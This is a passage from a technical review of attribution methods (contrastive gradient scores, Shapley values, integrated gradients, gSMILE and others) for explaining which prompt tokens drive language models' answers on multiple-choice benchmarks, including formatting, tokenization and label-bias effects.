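A contrastive explanation is an account of why a model chose one output instead of another. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) adapted three attribution methods for this: gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure. In each, they replaced the model's output for the predicted token with that output minus the model's output for an alternative token, the *foil*.

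One of their examples is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That token explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, much as "Answer:" explains why a letter follows. The contrastive version highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

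For a larger test, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the choice of a word. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". They wrote rules to mark the deciding word in 12 types of sentence, then checked how highly each method ranked that word for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Contrastive scores matched the marked words better overall, while ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. This is encouraging for multiple-choice questions, where a hint or a decisive word in the stem can be many tokens away from the answer.

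They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 considered more likely. Over 4,000 guesses, accuracy was 61.4% without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient × input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. For erasure, the contrastive version raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. These gains are statistically significant but small. GPT-2 was wrong in half of the cases, and those are the ones where an explanation of a test result is most wanted. In them, accuracy with either contrastive method was only 52.3%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

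Many methods can explain the gap between two options by subtracting the scores they already give for each one. With leave-one-out, Shapley values, gradient × input and integrated gradients, a token's score for the gap between A and B equals its score for A minus its score for B, as long as the other settings stay the same. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) also defines its method's contrastive scores by this subtraction.

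The gradient norm is an exception. Suppose a token's embedding has two numbers, and the gradients are (1, 0) for A's logit and (0, 1) for B's. Each has an L1 norm of 1, so subtracting the norms gives 0. But the gradient of the margin is (1, −1), with a norm of 2. One has to subtract the outputs before taking the norm, as Yin and Neubig do.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used contrastive attribution to explain errors on benchmarks of instruction following, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks. They applied AttnLRP to the logit of the first wrong token minus the logit of a token that would have steered the response towards a correct answer. In one case, the prompt prohibited commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote one instead of "and". The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, and it did in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

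Tan and colleagues found usable token pairs for only 17% to 41% of the errors, depending on the benchmark. On the instruction-following benchmark, they excluded two thirds of the errors because no replacement token met their criteria. Multiple-choice items avoid this problem because their options are the alternatives. Even with a good pair, the token scores did not always explain the error, and many mathematical errors remained unexplained after a layer-by-layer analysis.

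Tan and colleagues also required a logit difference above 1, partly because running a model at lower numerical precision can shift logits by up to about 0.5. The photosynthesis item has a margin of exactly 1, so it would just miss their threshold.

### Logits or probabilities?

A single logit has a deeper problem than the credit it gives to the instruction. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount g to all of them changes no probability:

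e^(a + g) / (e^(a + g) + e^(b + g) + …) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + …)

The amount g can depend on the input. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that one can therefore change a logit's gradients arbitrarily without changing the model's predictions. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering an image classifier so that a heatmap based on its logits changed radically while its output probabilities stayed the same.

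This does not affect the margin, because g cancels in the subtraction. The margin also equals log P(A) − log P(B), since both probabilities have the same denominator.

Probabilities are safe too, but the scores depend on which tokens the probabilities cover. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* distinguishes an answer's probability among the listed options from its probability among everything the model could write. In the running example, suppose that all tokens other than A and B together carry as much weight as one token with a logit of 5. The probability of A is then 57.6% with the full prompt, 11.4% without the instruction and 3.5% without the professor. The instruction scores 46 percentage points and the professor 54, so their scores are again similar. If the probability covers only A and B, the instruction scores 0 and the professor 68.

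A probability and its logarithm both saturate near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a probability that rises from 99% to 99.9999%. Its logarithm increases by only 0.01, but the log-odds increase by 9.2.

The choice of output can change which tokens stand out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured the effect of copying internal values between runs of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. The last token of a prompt's subject stood out more when the effect was measured by probability than by logit difference. For image classifiers, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods give markedly different results for logits and probabilities, and that explaining logits locates the relevant region better. Explaining a single logit can therefore work well in practice,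 despite the theoretical objection.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how models process multiple-choice questions, argues for using both logits and probabilities. Logits can show that part of a model lowers an option's score, an effect that is nearly invisible in a probability already close to zero. Probabilities show how the answer letters compare with the rest of the vocabulary, and they can be compared between models whose logits have different scales. For detecting a cue that favours one option over another, the gap between the two options seems the best default, with the probability of answering with any letter as a separate check.

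Comparisons between attribution methods can mislead if the methods explain different outputs. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), which uses attributions to study brain activity, explains a logit with its gradient methods but a probability with erasure. The two sets of scores could therefore disagree only because the outputs differ.

### Which rival option?

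With four options, the chosen one can be compared with any of the other three. If the model is wrong, the natural comparison is with the correct option. If it is right, the runner-up is a reasonable choice, but the analyst should fix the pair before editing the prompt. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) defines a confidence margin as the gap between the two highest-scoring options, whichever they are. This margin works as a measure of confidence but can mislead as an attribution target. In the running example, the gap is 1 in favour of A with the full prompt and 3 in favour of B without the professor. The professor's line would therefore score 1 − 3 = −2, even though it makes the model choose A.

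One way to avoid choosing a rival in advance is to explain every option. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ABLE*, calculate a score for each token of the question with respect to each option's text. The method is gradient × input, and each option's summed log-probability serves as a separate target. The result is a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each option. For the photosynthesis item, part of it might look like this, with invented scores and the tokens of "take in" combined:

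| Part of the stem | Oxygen | Carbon dioxide | Helium | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gas" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "take in" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "photosynthesis" | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

In the column for carbon dioxide, "gas" ranks above "take in", but it supports all four options equally, so it cannot explain a choice among them. Subtracting the column for oxygen leaves 0 for "gas" and 1 each for "take in" and "photosynthesis". Subtracting the column for helium instead leaves 0 for "gas", 1.5 for "take in" and 4 for "photosynthesis". Only the contrast with oxygen gives a large share of the weight to "take in", which gives the direction of gas exchange that the correct answer depends on.

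Wang and colleagues built ABLE to compare models rather than to find cues. They computed the matrices for 239 models on 1,200 items from six benchmarks, converted token scores to word scores to compare models with different tokenizers, and compressed the result into a short list of numbers per model. In one of their examples, two models give the same answer with clearly different scores. They also trained a classifier to tell whether two models had a documented relationship, such as one being fine-tuned from the other. On a dataset of only 135 pairs, it was 86.7% accurate with the compressed scores and 72.1% accurate with log-likelihoods.

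The scores therefore contain information about a model beyond its answers. But a high score may not identify the word the model relied on, and Wang and colleagues did not systematically test alternatives to gradient × input. The matrix also has rows only for the question, so it would not show a cue in the options, such as the only drink container among the recycling options.

How much the choice of rival option matters probably depends on the cue. The hints used by Guo and colleagues left the ratios among the other options nearly unchanged. A hint like that raises the hinted option's margin over each rival by about the same amount, so any rival would do. For words in the stem, Yin and Neubig's findings suggest that similar rivals lead to similar explanations. When they grouped 10,000 foils (rival words) by the scores each foil produced, one group for the word "he" consisted of female pronouns,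 and one for "man" contained inanimate nouns. Tan and colleagues tried three other token pairs for each of 12 errors. On average, 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens were the same as with the original pair, which is reassuring, though the test was very small.

### Tokens and length

"The logit of A" can be ambiguous because many tokenizers have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines prompts that call for one or the other. An analyst who picks the wrong one explains a token that the model was unlikely to produce. If the answer format is "(A)", the first token may be an opening parenthesis for every option, and then the margin at that position is always zero. The same happens with option texts that start with the same token, such as "carbon dioxide" and "carbon monoxide", if one explains only the first token, as the brain study does for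 long words.

Using the whole text solves that problem but makes the target depend on the option's length. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* averages the log-probabilities over an option's tokens. If "Carbon dioxide" has two tokens and "Oxygen" has one, this would halve every score in the carbon dioxide column above. The ranking within the column stays the same, but the contrast with oxygen changes from 0, 1 and 1 to −1, 0.25 and −0.5. "Photosynthesis" now appears to favour oxygen, though neither the model nor the prompt has changed.

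Subtracting the option's log-probability without the question leaves the stem's attribution scores unchanged, even if it changes which option wins, because the subtracted term does not depend on the stem. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) computes this term by scoring the option after the word "Answer:" alone. It uses this correction on OpenBookQA but divides by length in characters on MMLU, so attributions that followed its scoring would have a different kind of target on each benchmark.

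There is no agreed correction for option length. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, dividing the score by the number of characters often worked better than averaging on two benchmarks, but not for every training method. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that option length still correlated with the score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, after dividing by length in bytes. Single letters largely avoid the problem because they are all about equally short, as *Evalita-LLM* (2025) notes.

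Attribution can also entirely miss an advantage that comes from length. If the reference input for integrated gradients or Shapley values has a blank stem, the output at the reference already includes any preference for a short or common option, so no token receives credit for it. Suppose the correct answer is "Carbon dioxide", but "Oxygen" leads it by 3 with a blank stem and by 1 with the real one. The stem's scores then add up to −2, which favours carbon dioxide overall, but the model still chooses oxygen. Only the lead of 3 at the reference shows why, so the analyst has to report it separately.

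## What has attribution shown on real multiple-choice benchmarks?

Attribution has produced little evidence about spurious cues on real multiple-choice benchmarks. Its most convincing results on question answering are from 2018, on tests without lettered options. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 use multiple-choice items, but they mostly compare attribution scores with human expectations or with other attribution scores. The study that most directly claims to separate relevant cues from spurious ones does not test that claim.

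### Ignored question words

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applied integrated gradients to three neural networks that answered questions about images, tables and passages of text. The reference input was an empty question with the same image, table or passage, so the scores covered only the words of the question.

One question was "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". The network correctly answered "very", but only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. The researchers changed some of the low-scoring words, and the network still answered "very" when they asked how spherical the bricks were, and even when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

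To see how far this went, they ranked words by how often each one received the top score in a question, and deleted all but the highest-ranked words from every question. With no question at all, the network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy. With only the word "color" left, it kept more than half, so most of the remaining accuracy came from the image.

The stronger evidence comes from phrases that the researchers put in front of the questions. They wrote some phrases with words that tended to score high and others with words that scored low. None of the phrases should change the answer.

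| Phrase before the question | Words in the phrase | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | High-scoring | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High-scoring | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High-scoring | 31.7% |
| "tell me" | Low-scoring | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | Low-scoring | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | Low-scoring | 49.8% |

If a question counts as correct only when the network gets it right with all three phrases of a type, accuracy is 19% for the high-scoring phrases and 46.9% for the low-scoring ones. Length alone cannot explain the gap, since accuracy differs by 17 percentage points between "in not many words" and "answer this for me", which both have four words. The network evidently depended on words with high scores. Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that it used generic words such as "many" to decide what type of answer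 to give.

The same approach worked on a network that answers questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations, such as "take the first row". Phrases made of high-scoring words reduced its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while the control phrases reduced it only to 27.1%.

The table network also gave a right answer for the wrong reason when asked which nation earned the most gold medals. It chose the "first" operation, which gave the correct answer only because the table happened to list nations by rank. On a version of the test with altered tables, its accuracy fell to 23%. Integrated gradients attributed the choice of "first" mainly to a match between the question and a table column and, among the question words, to "gold". A high score on "gold" would have looked reassuring because the word is relevant, but the spurious cue was the order of the rows, which no word in the question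 refers to. The researchers noticed the problem because they could see which operation the network had chosen, which isn't possible with a language model that just answers "B".

The researchers examined 1,000 cases in which someone had added a misleading sentence to a text passage. The sentence failed to fool the network in 63% of cases when it lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and in 40% of the other cases. The attribution scores therefore helped predict which attacks would work, though far from perfectly.

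In the image study, Mudrakarta and colleagues excluded cases where the network gave the same answer without the question, because integrated gradients is uninformative when the input and the reference lead to the same prediction. The same restriction would matter for multiple-choice tests because it would exclude items that a model answers identically from the options alone, including those where one would most suspect an odd-one-out cue.

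It is also unclear whether integrated gradients works as well on current language models as on these small networks. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that it performs poorly on large language models because some inputs on the path from the reference to the prompt are unlike anything in the training data. But *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer models, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared.

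### How gSMILE works

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant of LIME that needs only a model's text responses. The program makes many versions of a prompt by dropping or replacing tokens, and collects the model's response to each. It then measures how much each response differs from the original one using *word mover's distance*, which represents every word as a vector and calculates the smallest total movement that turns the words of one text into the words of the other. As in LIME, the program fits a weighted linear formula whose coefficients are the token scores. However, the formula predicts the change in the response instead of the model's output, and each changed prompt is weighted according to its word mover's distance from the original. A heatmap displays the scores over the prompt.

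The paper does not discuss how this works when the response is a single letter, but one can work it out for the photosynthesis item. If the model answers A whenever A and B are tied, it answers A to the full prompt and B to only two of the eight versions, the stem alone and the stem with the instruction. If a changed answer counts as a distance of 1 and all versions have equal weight, the fit gives +0.5 for the stem, −0.5 for the professor's line and 0 for the instruction.

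The signs mean that the stem moves the response away from A, while the professor's line keeps it at A. But gSMILE's heatmaps show importance in lighter and darker shades of red. If the shade reflects the size of the coefficient, the stem and the professor's line look the same, although the stem favours the correct option and the professor's line favours a wrong one. Even with the signs, a reader couldn't tell whether the stem moves the response towards B, C or D, because the distance measures only how far the response is from A.

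Its size is not very meaningful either. For two one-word responses, word mover's distance is just the distance between the two word vectors. How far "B" is from "C" depends on where the embedding places these letters, not on the gases they label. If "D" is further from "B" than "C" is, a change from B to D counts for more than a change from B to C. Responses in words have a different problem, since "carbon dioxide" and "carbon monoxide" are probably close together even when only one of them is correct. If the model writes "Oxygen" instead of "A" because the instruction is missing, the distance can be large even though the choice is the same.

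gSMILE also includes a statistical test that should remove versions whose responses differ from the original only by chance. The test pools the word vectors of both responses, draws two random groups from the pool many times, and counts how often these groups are further apart than the real responses. With one letter on each side, the random groups can never be further apart than the real ones. The p-value is then always zero, and the test removes nothing.

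### gSMILE on MMLU

Dehghani and colleagues applied the method to MMLU questions with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and presented heatmaps for "selected" items. They write that such heatmaps can help diagnose whether a model relies on relevant or spurious cues. In their view, consistent highlighting of key terms suggests stable reasoning, while high scores on irrelevant tokens may mean misleading parts of the prompt can sway the model.

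They do not say how many items they examined, how they selected them or whether the model answered them correctly. They also planted no cue, so the right diagnosis is not known for any item. The claim is reasonable, but the heatmaps do not test it. The reassuring part of the claim also does not account for memorised items, whose key terms can score high through recall.

The paper evaluates gSMILE with several metrics, mostly on short prompts such as "What is the meaning of life?". To measure attribution accuracy, the researchers picked out the critical words in ten prompts by hand ("meaning" and "life" in that example) and checked how well gSMILE's scores ranked them above the other words. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, gSMILE scored 0.88 on Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and 0.84 on both gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

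This metric measures *plausibility*, how well the scores match what a person expects to matter, rather than *faithfulness*, how well they reflect what drives the model's output. Suppose a model follows the professor on the photosynthesis item and the hand-picked keywords are "photosynthesis" and "take in". A correct heatmap would highlight the professor's line and score badly on this metric, even though that line is the kind of cue the method is meant to find.

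To test faithfulness, Dehghani and colleagues correlated the accuracy metric with the three models' published benchmark results and got r = 0.994. Two of the models have the same score on the accuracy metric, 0.84, so the correlation depends on Claude 2.1 being higher on both measures. A standard significance test, which the paper does not report, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for three points. The benchmark results are also not comparable, because GPT-3.5's is an MMLU score, Llama's is an average from Vals AI, and Claude's comes from Anthropic's documentation. Even a solid correlation would show only that better models have more plausible heatmaps, not that any heatmap identifies what led to an answer.

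The researchers' stability test was more informative. They added one irrelevant token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both sets, was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama and 0.44 for Claude. If the two sets are the same size, an index of 0.45 means that they share about 62% of their tokens, so this trivial edit replaced more than a third of the tokens that seemed important for Llama and Claude.

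The linear formula also fits worse than the headline figures suggest. With 32 versions of the "meaning of life" prompt, it explained about 70% of the weighted variation in the responses for all three models. With 256 versions, it explained 43% for GPT-3.5, 24% for Llama and 27% for Claude. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that additional versions may dilute the overall pattern. A simpler explanation is that a formula with seven coefficients, one for each of the six words plus a constant, can fit 32 noisy results fairly well by luck. An MMLU item has many more tokens, so giving each its own coefficient would require correspondingly more versions.

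Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Changing a single token can alter a response out of proportion to the change in meaning, which undermines the assumption that a linear formula works near the original prompt. Damaged prompts can also cause hallucinations, which add noise to the scores, and a single explanation can require 1,024 responses. For future work, they propose changing one token while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, to confirm that a high score reflects a real influence on the answer. The MMLU heatmaps would need this check before anyone could use them to diagnose a spurious cue.

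### Comparing answers with explanations

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) asked in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on the same words in the prompt as the answer does. They collected more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets, including ECQA (common sense) and ARC-Easy (school science).

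The model first answered with the letter and text of an option. The researchers scored the prompt's tokens with the log-probability of this answer as the target. They then showed the model its answer, asked why it had made that choice, and sampled five explanations. For each explanation, they scored the tokens again with the explanation's log-probability as the target. They compared the two rankings of the tokens by Spearman's rank correlation, which is around 0 for unrelated rankings. They made this comparison with both LIME, using 500 changed prompts per explanation, and integrated gradients, using 25 steps.

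| Dataset | Model | Mean correlation with LIME | Mean correlation with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| ECQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The answers and explanations thus depended on only some of the same words, and the overlap varied between explanations of the same answer. In one ECQA example, the model chose "windy", and the words "sails" and "windy" had high attribution scores for that answer. The explanation that agreed most with the answer (0.25) said that wind fills sails, while the one that agreed least (0.08) was about calm seas.

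Agreement was almost the same for right and wrong answers, with mean correlations differing by at most 0.011 on any dataset. Agreement would not reveal a spurious cue either. A model that follows the professor and then explains that it trusts professors could have high agreement, because its answer and explanation both depend on the same line.

The most important result for cue detection is how little LIME and integrated gradients agree. Admoni and colleagues used each method to rank the five explanations of an answer by how well they matched it. Over 10,880 ECQA items, the two methods put the same explanation first only about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but it is no better than chance on these two measures, because two random rankings of five explanations would also share the top one 20% of the time and, on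 average, 60% of the top three.

A training experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned the models to prefer explanations that matched their answers. With LIME scores, the 8B model's mean correlation on ECQA rose from 0.182 to 0.206, while its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But improvements under one attribution method mostly did not appear under another. If both methods measured the same thing, explanations that matched the answer better under LIME should also have matched it better under integrated gradients.

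The scores also depend on which tokens the researchers count. They excluded the chat markers, the line break and a token that often stands for an arrow, and kept these fixed while they changed the rest of the prompt. The exclusions don't list the option letters or "Answer:", so these count as content. The main text describes punctuation as excluded, but a note in the appendix describes it as included. Since the option labels appear in both the answer and explanation prompts, similar scores on them could raise the correlation even if the answer and the explanation relied on different facts.

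### Medical questions

Apart from ABLE, which uses attribution scores to compare models, recent studies on established multiple-choice benchmarks come mainly from medicine. *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution scores with the judgement of 36 physician trainees. The trainees answered questions about patient cases from four benchmarks and marked each sentence of the case as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. The researchers kept labels only from trainees who had answered the question correctly, which left 1,300 questions. They scored the same sentences for three open models with ContextCite, which estimates how much each sentence contributed to a model's response.

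The researchers compared the sentences the trainees had marked as highly relevant with the same number of top-scoring sentences. Agreement was 65.9% for Llama 70B, 56.2% for Qwen 14B and 44.9% for Qwen 72B. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many sentences the trainees marked. If they marked half of the sentences in a case, random choices would match theirs half the time on average.

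Hao and colleagues observed that models often gave weight to superficial cues, such as an extreme laboratory value that did not bear on the question. Attribution may have found real spurious cues here, but disagreement with the trainees' labels does not prove it, because the trainees used "low relevance" for details that might help rule out an alternative. A model that relied on such a detail would be using legitimate evidence.

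To measure reliance on spurious information, the researchers therefore defined a *spurious rate* that does not use attribution. They removed every sentence that the trainees did not consider relevant and asked the model again. The spurious rate is the share of its originally correct answers that become wrong. If a model gets 100 questions right with the full cases and 12 of those wrong with the shortened ones, its rate is 12%. The rate measures reliance on spurious information only if the remaining sentences are enough to answer the question.

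In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) used attribution to explain a model's uncertainty instead of its choice. They adapted two language models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B, to assign probability to groups of options as well as to single options. For example, a model might assign 0.1 to B, 0.1 to C and 0.8 to "B or C" without dividing the 0.8 between them. The probability of C could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the width of this range, 0.8, is the uncertainty they used attribution to explain.

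Achara and colleagues scored the tokens in 100 questions per model from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, using a version of integrated gradients that averages over many other questions as references. Blanking out high-scoring tokens changed the width, their measure of uncertainty, more than blanking out random ones. This supports the claim that the scores identify tokens that affect the model's uncertainty, but Achara and colleagues note that it doesn't show those tokens are relevant to the medical question. They point out that two models can be equally uncertain, one because the evidence conflicts and the other because of the order of the options. Their method ranks only tokens in the question and options that contain a letter or digit, so it gives no score to the order of the options.

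*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) traces the choice of an answer letter to features inside the model rather than to parts of the prompt. Features are patterns of activity that respond to particular content. In two models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, the medical features were active while the model read the patient's case but inactive when it chose an answer, in all 60 cases. The model may still have used the case, since other parts of the network could have passed the information on in a different form.

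## How does benchmark formatting change the result?

Formatting tokens often get high attribution scores even when a model answers from knowledge, so a high score on "A." or "Answer:" is not by itself a sign of a spurious cue. One reason is that the model may not respond with a letter at all without the answer instruction. Explaining the margin instead of a single logit removes most of that effect. Formatting tokens can still score highly because many models put a lot of attention on the first token of any prompt, and because the labels in a lettered test link each option's text to the answer.

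### The first token

Each attention head in a transformer computes its own set of attention weights. These weights must add up to 1 at every position, so a head can't switch off when the text contains nothing relevant to its function. In many language models, the spare weight goes to the first token, which is available to all later positions. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*.

A method based on attention weights can therefore rank the first token highest even if the model uses almost no information from it. Leave-one-out can instead score the first token too low. If the analyst deletes it, the next token moves to the front and may become the attention sink, so the score can be near zero even though the model needs some token in that position.

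In the photosynthesis prompt, the first token is "Answer", from the instruction. A chat model usually receives a special start marker first, so "Answer" is no longer the first token. Its attribution score can differ between the two formats for reasons unrelated to photosynthesis.

### From the option text to the letter

On a lettered test, a model must identify the right option and then name its letter. To isolate the naming step, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* uses questions that contain their own answer. For example, a prompt states that corn is yellow and then asks what colour corn is. Every model in the study answered correctly when it could name the colour, so any mistake in the lettered version came from the format.

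The study then ran models on two versions of an item, with the correct option under different letters, and copied internal values at the last token from one run into the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the output of layer 24 was enough to change the letter the model chose. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, some models internally favoured A, B, C or D at first and switched to the labels in the prompt only in a late layer.

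In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) examined positions before the last token using linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal values at one position. At the line break after an option, the probes could often predict whether the model would choose that option. Probes trained on school science questions also worked on simple colour questions, where they picked the right option every time from the middle layers on.

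Other probes could identify the winning option at the line break after the last option, before the model had processed "Answer:". Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place to test whether this information concerned the option or its letter. At that line break, the probes could still identify the winning option's position in the list but not its letter. Close to the answer, they could identify only the letter. The two models in the study, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, therefore seem to choose an option before determining its letter.

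A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. However, Wong and colleagues report that editing the internal values supported the same account. The model can store its judgment of an option at the line break only if the stem comes before the options, because each position in these models has access only to earlier text.

A line break or a label can therefore matter a great deal even in a model that has no bias. An attention-based method might highlight the line break after "Carbon dioxide" because later positions read the model's judgment of that option from there. Gradient × input traces back to the embeddings, so it can assign much of that credit to "Carbon dioxide" and "photosynthesis" instead.

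### A choice prompt in 49 pieces

The most detailed measurement of how much credit attribution methods can give to formatting comes from market research. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) studies language models that stand in for consumers. It is a working paper, and its current version covers recent models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer. One prompt asks the model to answer with a single letter to show which of two flights it prefers. Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, and Flight B costs $350 and takes two. The layout is similar to that of a benchmark item, but neither answer is wrong.

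Mohammadi divided the prompt into 49 pieces: the two prices, the two travel times, and 45 other words, punctuation marks and line breaks. An underscore replaces each missing word. The target is the log-odds of A over B, which equals the margin. The Shapley values are averages over 1,000 random orders of adding the pieces. The table gives some of the results for Muse Glimmer, where a positive number means that the piece favours Flight A.

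| Piece | Shapley value | Effect when added alone to the underscores | Effect in the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (Flight A) | +0.19 | +0.25 | +1.88 |
| "5 hours" (Flight A) | −0.20 | +0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (Flight B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | +1.50 |
| "2 hours" (Flight B) | −0.37 | +0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B." in the answer instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |
| "B:" as Flight B's label | −0.95 | −3.88 | −1.75 |

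Mohammadi measured the flights' share of the credit by summing absolute Shapley values. The four pieces containing prices and travel times received 11.2% of the total, only slightly more than the 8.2% they would receive if all 49 pieces had equal credit. Over 16 versions of the flight question, their median share was 8.6% for Muse Glimmer and 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B, the highest of the four models. For Muse Glimmer, the answer instruction alone had a median share of 40.1%.

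The last column shows that Muse Glimmer's choice depends substantially on the flights' values. Removing any one of the four values from the full prompt moved the log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31, about as much as removing "B." did. When one flight was better in one respect and no worse in the other, all four models chose it with a probability above 90%.

The Shapley values are small because most of the prompts in the average have many gaps, and a price means little without the words around it. A lone "B." among underscores moved the answer strongly towards B. The model may simply have repeated a letter it could see, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the "A" in the instruction moved the answer by only 0.69 when added alone. The Shapley value for "$350" has the wrong sign. It leans slightly towards B, although Flight B's high price favours Flight A in the full prompt.

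As in the flight example, token-level Shapley values on a benchmark item could easily give most of the credit to the option labels and the instruction, even if the model knows the answer.

Formatting can also be a spurious cue. When Mohammadi inserted four invisible characters after the question, Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing Flight A rose from 43.8% to 53.1%, which changed its preferred answer. Five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing Flight A from 91.5% to 59.3%.

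The layout and wording also change the effects of other parts of the prompt. Mohammadi wrote ten harmless edits, such as a semicolon in place of a comma or "Option" in place of "Flight", and tried all 1,024 combinations. Raising Flight A's price by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 3.25 with the original wording and by 2.50 with all ten edits. Adding "only" before "$200" made Flight A more likely in 347 combinations and less likely in 429, and made no difference in 248. A score for the professor's line in one layout may therefore not apply to another.

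### Words that announce the format

Formatting words scored highly under a quite different method as well. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of the model's response to the actual prompt with its probability when one token is unknown:

score(i) = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

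The denominator is the average probability of the response when each token in the vocabulary is put in position i. The average weights each token by its probability in that position, given the rest of the prompt. The method therefore needs no underscore or other arbitrary replacement.

In a prompt that labels its parts "Sentence:" and "Question:", these two words had high scores in most of the models shown. The score was lower in GPT-Neo, whose tokenizer splits "Sentence" into two tokens. In another prompt, all the models' tokenizers split "Passage" into two tokens, and it had a lower score than "Question", which stayed whole. The evidence is thin because it covers only seven prompts and eight models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and includes no multiple-choice items.

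A likely reason is that when one piece of a split word is unknown, the other piece and the context may make it easy to guess, so little information is missing. In one exception, the second half of "Passage" had a negative score in Llama 3.2 1B, and the model gave a more coherent response when Shilpika and colleagues changed the word to "Passentence".

By the same reasoning, an option label can seem unimportant even though the model needs it to name the option. Suppose the labels "A.", "C." and "D." make it 99% certain that the missing letter is B. The denominator is then at least 99% of the numerator, so the score of "B" can't exceed log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. Mohammadi's underscores don't restore the missing letter in this way, which may be part of why letters scored so highly in that study.

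### Label and position bias

A model has a *label bias* if it favours a letter regardless of which option it labels, and a *position bias* if it favours a place in the list. The usual layout doesn't separate the two, because the first option is always A. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Chujie Zheng and colleagues tested for such biases by moving the correct option to the same position in every question. The models' accuracy rose or fell sharply depending on the position.

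Newer models still have the problem. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested 13 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions. Each question and its four options are made of random words, and the correct option is assigned at random. The models saw five worked examples before each question. Nowak and colleagues then moved the correct options to the same position in the examples and the test question.

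When the options were labeled with letters and the models answered with letters, their mean accuracy ranged from 40% to 95%, above the 25% expected from guessing. A fixed preference for one letter can't explain this, because a model that always answers C is right every time if the correct options are at C and never if they are elsewhere, which averages roughly 25%. The models must have picked up the pattern in the examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which scored 95%, referred to the examples' answers in its reasoning.

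Nowak and colleagues then replaced the option letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option. A separate program matched this text to the closest option. Mean accuracy on NonsenseQA fell to between 27% and 54%. Answering in words had a larger effect than removing the letters.

The exact numbers are uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. The text gives an accuracy of around 25% with the original random order, but the table lists values from 34% to 99% for that order. No model could get 99% without a pattern in the answers, so the table or its headings probably contain an error.

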